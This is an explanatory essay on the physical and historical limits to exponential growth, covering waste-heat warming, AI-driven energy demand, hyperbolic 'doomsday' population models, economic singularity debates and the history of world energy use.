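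238 + Q = τσT⁴

Without waste heat, the temperature is T₀ = 288 and the balance is 238 = τσT₀⁴. Dividing the first equation by the second removes τ and σ, and taking the fourth root gives

T / T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the whole planet. By this formula, that heat warms the surface by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases added by people contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much, so waste heat is a negligible part of present global warming. Rearranging the formula gives the waste heat, and therefore the energy use, that would produce any given warming.

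| Warming from waste heat | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 1% | Years at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 3.3 | 80 | 440 | 190 |
| 6 °C | 20 | 510 | 630 | 270 |
| 42 °C | 172 | 4,300 | 840 | 370 |
| 85 °C (water boils) | 432 | 10,700 | 930 | 410 |

The middle rows show Balbi and Lingam's two thresholds. The first, 6 °C, comes from ecological models in which rapid warming of that size causes extinctions that lead to further extinctions, until biodiversity collapses worldwide. The second is about 42 °C, at which a planet like the Earth could enter a "moist greenhouse" state and lose much of its liquid water. The last row agrees with Murphy's claim that growth of 2.3 percent a year would bring the Earth to boiling point in about 400 years.

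Balbi and Lingam conclude that such a planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, if the rate is about 1 percent a year. They count from around 1800, when the world used about a thirtieth of the energy it uses now. Growth of exactly 1 percent a year from that level would reach the lower threshold in about 970 years and the higher one in about 1,180, so their figure of 1,000 years is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

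Their model is simple, with one average temperature for the whole planet and a fixed reflectivity. When they tested it on a forecast of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in a detailed climate simulation. An error of this size hardly affects the timescale. Even if engineers cut the waste heat from each unit of energy by nine-tenths, growth of 1 percent a year would cancel the gain in 231 years.

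Solar power heats the planet less, because most of the sunlight that a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. For perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels, this heat equals 30 percent of the power they produce, which delays each threshold by about 120 years at 1 percent growth. Panels covering the entire planet would add 102 watts per square metre, enough to warm it by about 27 °C, which is past the 6 °C threshold but short of the 42 °C one. Further growth would then need another source, because the panels would already be using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

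In Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue Murphy based on a dinner conversation, the economist asks whether technology could beam the heat away. The physicist replies that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is the low-grade energy left after use. Balbi and Lingam see some ways around the limit. A civilisation could shade the planet from part of its sunlight, or move its industry into space, where it could spread the heat over a much larger area. It could also stop increasing its energy use.

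### Would growth at AI's rate bring the limits closer?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, bring several of these limits together and argue that AI could make them urgent. Robert Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan business school and Steven Smith is at the rocket company Blue Origin. They describe collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing. Their formula for the time to a limit is

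t = k / r

Here r is the continuous growth rate and k is usually the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. (Bartlett used k for the growth rate itself.) The physical limit and present use fix k, so the growth rate determines how soon use reaches the limit.

| Limit | k at 1% | Years at 1% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 61 |
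| Waste heat brings the Earth to 100 °C | 10.0 | 1,000 | 67 |
| Fusion fuel in the oceans runs out | 19.3 | 1,930 | 147 |
| The Sun's full output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 204 |
| Speed of light stops expansion | 43.6 | 4,360 | 237 |

The temperature reaches the boiling point 70 years later in this calculation than in the waste-heat calculation because Nachtrieb and Smith leave out the greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 kelvins instead of 255 reduces k to about 9.3.

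The row for fusion fuel shows the effect of compounding most clearly. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to last 25 billion years at present rates of energy use. With 1 percent annual growth, it would last less than 2,000 years. Fuel is a stock that gets used up, so k here depends on total consumption and rises somewhat with the growth rate, reaching 22 at 15 percent growth.

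The last row shows when the speed of light becomes a problem for Kardashev's galaxy. A civilisation that fills a sphere of stars and needs 1 percent more energy each year must enlarge the sphere's volume by 1 percent a year, and so its radius by a third of 1 percent. After about 4,400 years, the radius reaches 300 light years and the edge has to move outwards at the speed of light. This is some 1,400 years before Kardashev's figure for a galaxy. At 15 percent growth, the edge would reach that speed at a radius of only 20 light years.

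The arithmetic in the paper is mostly sound, but its most striking result, that 15 percent growth cuts the time to boiling from 1,000 years to 67, applies a growth rate to the wrong starting point. Data centres' electricity demand has recently grown by 15 percent a year, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply that rate from the start to the whole world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year. They also say AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. According to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, that share, 415 terawatt-hours, was the demand of all data centres, and much of their work is not AI.

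A fairer test starts with the data centres themselves. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is 1.75 exajoules, or about 1/360 of world energy use. Since ln 360 is about 5.9, the distance to the boiling point rises from 10.0 to 15.9, and

t = 15.9 / 0.15 ≈ 106 years

Data centres would need the first 39 of those years to reach the world's present energy use. By the end, energy use for everything else, growing at 2 percent a year, would be less than a thousandth of the total. The paper applies separate growth rates to AI and other energy uses in its simulation, but not in its table of dates.

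Even so, overstating the starting point 360-fold shortens the result by only 39 years. The assumption that 15 percent growth will last matters much more, because over 106 years it amounts to an eight-million-fold increase. The rate is realistic for now. Demand rose 17 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and the agency projects that it will roughly double by 2030. Another 22 doublings would have to follow. Nachtrieb and Smith list things that might slow AI's growth before then, including expensive electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of human-written text for training.

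### Limits on economies and computers

Holden Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to the whole economy in *This Can't Go On*. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within 20.

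This limit is less firm than the one on energy, because economic value is not a physical quantity. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky reported that some readers found his conclusion obvious, while others thought creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. He had already granted that each atom could conceivably support several present-day economies, but only after a transformation far beyond anything in human history. He thought it much more likely that people would run out of new ideas and resources. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) describes a long dispute over such limits, often between natural scientists and economists, who have no common framework for settling it.

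Karnofsky considers three ways in which the present period of growth could end: growth could fade away, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could speed up and reach its limits much sooner than 8,200 years from now. He doesn't predict that growth will stay steady for all that time and then halt. The calculation rules out steady growth for ever, but gives no reason to expect one of these endings over the others. He bases the possibility of the third on other evidence, that economic growth has sped up over the past several thousand years and that advanced AI might speed it up again.

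*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) derives a limit on computing from the expansion of the universe. Because the expansion is accelerating, distant matter eventually moves out of reach even of light. The paper calculates that a civilisation could ever collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules by sending machines out at close to the speed of light and having them beam energy home.

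Processing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, takes at least k_B × T × ln 2 joules, where T is the computer's temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. An accelerating universe has a minimum temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. Dividing the available energy by the minimum energy needed per bit shows that at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits can be processed over the whole future.

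Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. Going from a single bit to their total takes 399 doublings, or just under 600 years at 18 months each. Computers already process far more than one bit, so the true maximum is shorter. Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology* reported at the time that people in the chip industry expected Moore's law to break down within a decade or two.

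The cosmic limit was thus at least thirty times as far away as the limit engineers expected to reach. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and added that nobody could guarantee that computers would ever reach the physical limits. A physical limit sets the latest date at which growth could end, but manufacturing problems, costs or a lack of demand can end it sooner.

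### What follows from a finite limit

For any finite limit, however large, ln M / ln(1 + g) is a finite number of years, so growth at a constant positive rate must end if the growing quantity has a physical ceiling. The proof is sound, and it holds even for growth of 1 percent a year. The economist Noah Smith accepted the point in a reply to Murphy on his blog, Noahpinion, but objected that it is no use for understanding economic growth over the next hundred years. His objection holds for waste heat, because a century of growth at 1 percent would multiply energy use by 2.7 and raise the resulting warming from about 0.01 °C to 0.03 °C.

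The proof also does not show how growth would end. At 1 percent a year, nearly two centuries would pass between the first degree of warming from waste heat and the sixth. People would have several generations to notice the heat, pay for its effects and change how they used energy. At 15 percent, the same interval would be about 12 years, which could well be too short for them to respond. The formula gives the date at which growth would reach the limit if its rate never changed, but people who saw the limit coming would have reason to change the rate.

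Past growth rates have not lasted anywhere near a thousand years. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote that at the current rate of growth, human heat production would be comparable to the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Reaching that point so soon would require growth of roughly 5 percent a year. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, growth averaged about 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate it would take more than 450 years.

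A small but steady decline in the growth rate can keep energy use from growing without bound. Suppose energy use grows by 1 percent this year, and the growth rate then falls each year by a hundredth of itself, to 0.99 percent, 0.98 percent and so on. Energy use keeps growing but never exceeds about 2.7 times its present level, because all the yearly rates add up to only 100 percent. If data centres' 15 percent growth rate fell by a twentieth of itself each year, their demand would level off at about twenty times the present amount, or some 6 percent of the energy the world uses today.

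## What kind of growth would reach a singularity?

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but a formula in which the growth rate rises with the quantity may reach it on a calculable date. World population followed such a formula fairly closely for centuries. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois extended it, half in jest, and calculated that it would give an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

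### The equation

Suppose the speed of growth depends on the size N in this way:

dN/dt = a × N^(1+k)

Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, a × N^k. The exponent k sets how strongly the rate depends on N (it is unrelated to the k in the formula for the time to a physical limit). If k is 0, the rate is always a and growth is exponential. If k is 1, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever N doubles.

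To solve the equation for k above zero, collect everything containing N on one side, which gives N^(−1−k) dN = a dt, and integrate from the starting size N₀:

(N₀^(−k) − N^(−k)) / k = a × t

Rearranging for N gives

N(t) = (N₀^(−k) − k × a × t)^(−1/k)

The expression in brackets starts out positive and shrinks by the same amount every year. As it approaches zero, N rises without limit, so the singularity comes at

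t* = N₀^(−k) / (k × a) = 1 / (k × r)

where r is the growth rate at the start, a × N₀^k. With k = 1 and growth of 1 percent a year, infinity is 100 years away. With k = 0.01 it is 10,000 years away, but the date is still finite. When k is exactly 0, the integral is a logarithm and the solution is N₀ × e^(at), which has no such date.

The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all grow at 1 percent a year to begin with.

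| Years from the start | k = 0 (exponential) | k = ½ | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.108 | 1.111 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 4 | infinite |
| 200 | 7.39 | infinite | – |

After ten years the largest and smallest differ by about half a percent, which is less than the error in most historical statistics.

Any moment can serve as the start, so the growth rate is always 1 / (k × the time left). The next doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the time left. For k = 1 that is half, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example of the self-improving designers. For k = ½ each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and the doubling times still add up to a finite total.

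A rising growth rate isn't enough by itself to produce a singularity. If the rate rises with the logarithm of N instead of a power of N, N grows as a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, and never becomes infinite in finite time.

### Doomsday

*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) contrasts the growth of human and animal populations. Animals in a fixed space compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and their population follows an S-curve. The paper proposes that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people would then make the coalition stronger, so the growth rate would rise with the population.

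To test this, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and his two colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed merely to copy another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This corresponds to k = 1.01. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. They remarked that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the formula gives a plausible population of about 200,000 a million years ago, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

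The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. TIME magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. The paper seriously proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. Without one, it warned, our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

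The historian Henry Adams had read a date off an accelerating curve half a century earlier, but von Foerster's formula stayed accurate for an unusually long time. The table compares it with population estimates that the economist Kremer compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and with a United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion for 2025, reported in Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026). Each of Kremer's growth rates is an average over the period up to the next date in his series.

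| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Growth rate in formula | Estimated growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.30% | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.78% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% | about 1% |

For three decades after 1960, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-ups including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The second title was still accurate in 1990, when there were about 6 percent more people than the formula gave. The population fell below the formula's figure only later in the 1990s. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula implied that the population would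 be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The growth rate fell behind the formula before the size of the population did. The economist Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968. By 1980 it was below what the formula required, but the population was still larger than predicted because earlier growth had put it ahead. Anyone checking only the number of people would have noticed the break more than ten years late.

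When the predicted doomsday date passed, the world had a little over 8 billion people. Based on UN figures, the population grew by an average of about 1 percent a year in the decade to 2025. The UN expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

### Why population growth sped up and then slowed

Kremer replaced von Foerster's loose idea of a coalition with an economic model. Suppose output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. Output per person is then A × p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land. Kremer assumed, following Malthus, that whenever income per person rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children until it falls back. Holding income at that level makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so the population's percentage growth rate is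 1/(1−α) times that of technology, or three times if α is two-thirds.

Technology depends on people in turn. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where g is research output per person. Putting the two steps together gives

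dp/dt = (g / (1 − α)) × p²

which is the explosive equation with k = 1. More people have more ideas, which feed more people.

Kremer checked the prediction against population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line gave close to zero growth for a population of zero. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population. This second test is useful because it doesn't depend on the million-year population estimates.

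The same model explains the slowdown. People can have children only so fast, so once technology improves faster than the population can grow to match, income rises above subsistence and stays there. At higher incomes people tend to have fewer children, partly because education takes longer and a parent who stays at home gives up higher wages. This change from large families to small ones, after death rates have fallen, is called the demographic transition. Fertility worldwide fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The later figure is close to the family size von Foerster had asked for.

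Growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to extra people. Physical limits of the kind that Murphy or Balbi and Lingam calculated were still far off. Kremer stressed that in his model the acceleration ends through rising income and falling fertility, without overpopulation or environmental collapse.

Kremer's data also support Christiano's reply to Felten that population has grown superexponentially, with its annual growth rate rising from about 0.001 to 1 percent. His estimates start at 0.0003 percent a year a million years ago and reach 0.003 percent by 25,000 BC, 0.03 percent by 5000 BC, 0.14 percent by 1000 BC and 1.1 percent in the 1930s. The early figures are very rough and the rate sometimes fell for long periods, but errors in the data are unlikely to explain an increase of several thousandfold. Felten also wrote at Princeton CITP that he knew of no theoretical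 basis for expecting a literal singularity. Kremer's model provides one, although it also includes the reason the singularity never arrives.

Christiano thought the useful question was whether technology leaves room for growth of 10 or 100 percent a year. He argued that most people would call growth that fast a singularity even if nothing became infinite.

Superexponential growth also occurs in financial markets, where it usually ends in losses. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes a model that detects faster-than-exponential rises in share prices accompanied by accelerating oscillations. Applied to American share prices from 1950 to 2008, it identified the bubbles that ended in 1987, 1997, 1998 and 2000. In a bubble, rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further, until buyers run out.

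### From people to economic output

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He preferred it to population as a measure of the capacity to innovate because richer societies can pay for more research even if they have fewer children.

He illustrates the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is therefore four times as large in the next generation, and adds 4 units to each input. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, each input grows from 6 to 42, and output grows 49-fold to 1,764.

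Standard growth models avoid a singularity by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Robert Solow, who developed the best known of these models, joked that a quantity exceeding any bound eventually is different from it doing so "before Christmas". Roodman objects that such models produce steady growth only because economists build that assumption into them.

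His data run from 10,000 BC to 2019. He takes output to be $1.6 billion at the start (4 million people living on $400 a year each), and it reaches $73.6 trillion by the end. A smooth hyperbola can't account for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, so he added random shocks, using a branch of calculus that financial economists apply to share prices. A shock in his model changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth. In one simulated history output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

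The fitted exponent k was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance of no explosion was about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity avoidable. These odds assume that the model has the right form.

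There are signs that Roodman's model does not fully fit the historical record. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of its forecasts, so the industrial revolution was a larger break than the model's random shocks could easily explain. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model implies. As a rough check, the growth rate on a hyperbola equals 1 / (k × the time left), so a hyperbola with k = 0.55 that ends in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output had taken 19 years to double by then, which is 3.7 percent a year.

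Roodman reads infinite output as a sign that the model has left the range in which it is accurate, much as Hut reads singularities in physics. New inventions take time to spread, for example, and that delay alone would keep output finite. Output could still become enormous, most plausibly through AI, which might restore a feedback that people no longer supply. It could also collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed as they ran out. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could lead to either outcome, which is a much weaker claim than predicting the date of a singularity.

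### One accelerating curve or several exponentials

Growth can speed up without any equation of this kind. Suppose an old economy of 100 units doubles every 900 years, and a new one of 1 unit doubles every 15. The total grows slowly for decades. After about a century the new economy has caught up with the old one, and the total soon grows at nearly the new economy's rate. Growth is superexponential during this transition, but it then settles into a faster exponential and never reaches a singularity.

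*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the past two million years of world output as a series of exponential modes, each with its own doubling time. Hanson's preferred version has three modes. Under hunting, output doubled every 224,000 years. Farming overtook hunting around 4900 BC and doubled output every 909 years, and industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's curve has about eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a hyperbola, so it should fit better.

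Each of Hanson's economic modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Another such change would make output double every one to three weeks, and he thought this might happen within a century. The estimate rests on only three earlier jumps, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The industrial mode has also been slower than he estimated, with output still taking 19 years to double in 2019. Roodman notes that even a chain of exponentials would reach a singularity if revolutions kept coming at ever shorter intervals.

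In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) questioned whether anyone can tell these histories apart. He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seemed to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better archaeological data were, if anything, weakly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thought a one-off change explained this at least as well as a trend running back to the start of farming.

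The ancient evidence for accelerating growth depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's table, the population grew by about 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of the table's 170 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, which means growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible. Von Foerster's fitted curve gives 95 million for the same date.

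Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration, but thought this removed only one piece of the evidence for accelerating growth. Growth plainly sped up after 1500, where the records are better, and he argued that three exponentials fit that period very badly. He also thought that a model with twice as many adjustable numbers should be preferred only if it fits much better. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, called the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

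Garfinkel's hypothesis is that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means k = 1. Evidence against that would not rule out Roodman's value of k = 0.55, which also leads to a singularity. Garfinkel's proposal of a one-off change is a more serious challenge to the idea of a singularity, because a single increase in the growth rate doesn't imply that another will follow.

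The physicist Yakovenko (2025) takes a position between the two sides in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*. For k = 1, the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls in a straight line towards zero, so a plot of 1/N tests for a hyperbola just as a logarithmic scale tests for an exponential. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2023, Yakovenko finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,000 years, and then growth gradually sped up. It became hyperbolic only around 1700, heading for a singularity in 2030, but in this century 1/N has departed from the straight line. If this is right, the hyperbola lasted about three hundred years, much less than the "two millennia" in von Foerster's paper. Yakovenko's own curve peaks in 2030, half a century before the UN expects population to peak, so it may also be a poor guide beyond the data.

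### A low rate can be explosive

The growth rate alone does not show which kind of process produced it. World population grew by 1.1 percent a year in the 1930s and by about 1 percent a year in the decade to 2025. Someone in 1930 who assumed exponential growth would have expected the population to double in about 65 years. Someone who had noticed that the rate was rising in proportion to the population could have used 1 / (k × r) with k = 1 and predicted a singularity 93 years later, in 2023.

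The second forecast, based on hyperbolic growth, would have been more accurate for decades. By 1990, the population was 2.7 times its 1930 level. Exponential growth would have multiplied it by 1.9 and hyperbolic growth by 2.8. Today's growth rate is almost the same as in 1930, but it is falling, so the hyperbolic formula no longer applies. The UN expects the population to grow by only about a quarter before it peaks.

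## What happened to the growth of energy use?

Half a century before von Foerster, the American historian Henry Adams looked for a law of history in the growth of energy use. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he used coal output to measure progress and estimated that the world's output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each decade back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

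Adams was counting the useful power obtained from coal, not the tonnes burned. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000* gives coal use equivalent to 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 and 480 million in 1900, a 17-fold rise, or a doubling about every 15 years. Adams thought engines had become three or four times better at turning coal into power over the same period, which would mean useful power rose between 51 and 69 times. His estimate of six doublings, a 64-fold rise, falls within that range. But it applied only to coal. Wood and other plant matter supplied most of the world's energy until 1903, and total energy use grew by only 1.6 percent a year between 1840 and 1900.

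Henry Adams called his law "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and expected every American who lived to see 2000 to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied useful power by 1,024, but world energy use rose only about 8.5-fold in the twentieth century, so efficiency would have had to improve 120-fold to make up the difference. Coal use was the first to fall behind the predicted growth. It grew by 4.3 percent a year in the decade to 1910, but by only 0.6 percent a year over the next forty years, which included two world wars, the Depression and the rise of oil.

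### Adams's date for the limit of thought

Adams tried a bolder calculation in an essay dated 1 January 1909, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which is reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry, in which ice turns to water and water to steam at definite points. Human thought, he proposed, had passed through a long Religious Phase and then a Mechanical Phase, which ran from 1600 to 1900. He assumed that the speed of thought in each phase was the square of its speed in the one before, and that the length of each phase was therefore the square root of the previous length:

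Religious: 300² = 90,000 years

Mechanical: 300 years, ending in 1900

Electric: √300 ≈ 17.5 years, ending in 1917

Ethereal: √17.5 ≈ 4 years, ending in 1921

Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted a hundred years longer, the same square-root steps would give √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, moving the limit to about 2025.

The result depends on measuring time in years. In months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600, and the square root of that gives an Electric Phase of 60 months, ending in 1905. In centuries, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3, and the square root gives an Electric Phase of 1.73 centuries, ending in 2073. There is no historical reason to choose years over months or centuries, so the dates are meaningless.

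The rule does not lead to a singularity either. The square roots go 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on, approaching one year but never falling below it, so the phases would continue for ever. Adams got a final date only because he stopped at the Ethereal Phase, when he supposed thought would have only itself left to work on.

His coal figures did not support the squares either, because a quantity that doubles every ten years is an ordinary exponential, with no phases. In the 1904 chapter he had admitted that any other formula would do as well, and that he used squares because they were simple and convenient. He was also less certain than his dates suggest, leaving the real values for physicists to find and allowing that the last phase might be followed by a long stationary period of the kind John Stuart Mill had foreseen.

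### World energy use since 1800

Encyclopédie de l'énergie's totals include firewood, which many older series leave out. The growth rates below follow from them.

| Period | Use at the end (exajoules a year) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 20 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1850–1900 | 46 | 1.6% | 42 years |
| 1900–1950 | 90 | 1.4% | 51 years |
| 1950–1970 | 217 | 4.5% | 16 years |
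| 1970–1980 | 290 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| 1980–1990 | 343 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 1990–2000 | 387 | 1.2% | 58 years |

In the two decades after 1950, energy use grew about three times as fast as in the half-century before. The boom lasted until the oil crisis of 1973, and Budyko made his forecast about waste heat near the end of it.

World energy use grew more slowly in the 1990s partly because it fell by 27 percent in Russia and eastern Europe after the end of communism. In the rest of the world it grew by about 2 percent a year.

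Energy use has continued to grow at a similar pace since. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports growth of 1.3 percent in 2025, just below the average for the previous decade. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the agency's total as 655 exajoules. At 1.3 percent a year, energy use would double in 54 years. The IEA attributes the slowdown from 2 percent in 2024 to a slightly weaker world economy, less need for cooling and faster gains in efficiency.

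The Energy Institute's figures for the same year are different, with growth of 1.7 percent to just over 600 exajoules, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026). Both totals and growth depend heavily on how statisticians count electricity generated without fuel. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) explains that the Energy Institute used to count 100 terawatt-hours of solar power as 250, the amount of fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it, but now counts it as 100. Solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is about 2 of the 8 exajoules that the IEA says the world added. Under the old method, it would be more than 5, and the year's growth would be above 11 exajoules. Under the new method, a shift from coal to solar power therefore slows the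 measured growth of primary energy even if people use just as much electricity.

Population growth accounts for more than half of the long-run growth in energy use. Between 1800 and 2000, energy use grew by 1.7 percent a year and population by 1.0 percent, so use per person rose by 0.7 percent a year, enough to quadruple it in two centuries. Combining the energy series with Kremer's population figures, and with United Nations figures for later years, shows how much each contributed over shorter periods.

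| Period | Energy use | Population | Use per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1960 | 1.9% a year | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 1960–1980 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 1980–2000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | about zero |
| 2025 | 1.3% | about 1% | less than 0.5% |

The post-war boom combined the fastest population growth in history with an unusual rise in energy use per person. Both then slowed, and the average person's energy use did not rise for twenty years after 1980. In *The Olduvai Theory*, Duncan took that plateau as the prelude to collapse. He predicted that energy production per person would start falling steeply around 2008 and that the world's population would fall to about two billion by around 2050. Instead, both energy use and population were at record levels in 2025.

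### American electricity

Electricity generation in the United States grew faster than total energy use, and its growth later slowed more sharply. According to government statistics, generation rose from about 330 terawatt-hours in 1950 to 1,860 in 1973, an increase of between 7 and 8 percent a year. Utilities planned for demand to double every ten years, or grow about 7 percent a year, so each decade they had to build as much capacity as already existed. Because power stations take years to build, utilities had to order them based on forecasts.

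*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes how such forecasts came about. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that promoted nuclear power, extended past growth in electricity demand to 2000 to show how many nuclear plants the country would need, and assumed that the plants would be cheap. Later in the decade the analyst Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of the nation's primary energy going into power stations had risen by 2.6 percent a year for decades. He extended the trend to 2000 and got a share of 50 percent, but the actual share was 33 percent. His trend would have reached 100 percent after another 27 years, and he did not consider at what level below that it might stop.

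In October 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Growth in electricity use fell to a few percent a year. Utilities that ordered plants in 1973 for 7 percent annual growth were expecting national generation to reach about 3,660 terawatt-hours in 1983, but it reached only about 2,300. Nuclear plants did not get cheaper, although the Commission had predicted they would, and by the 1980s utilities had stopped ordering new ones.

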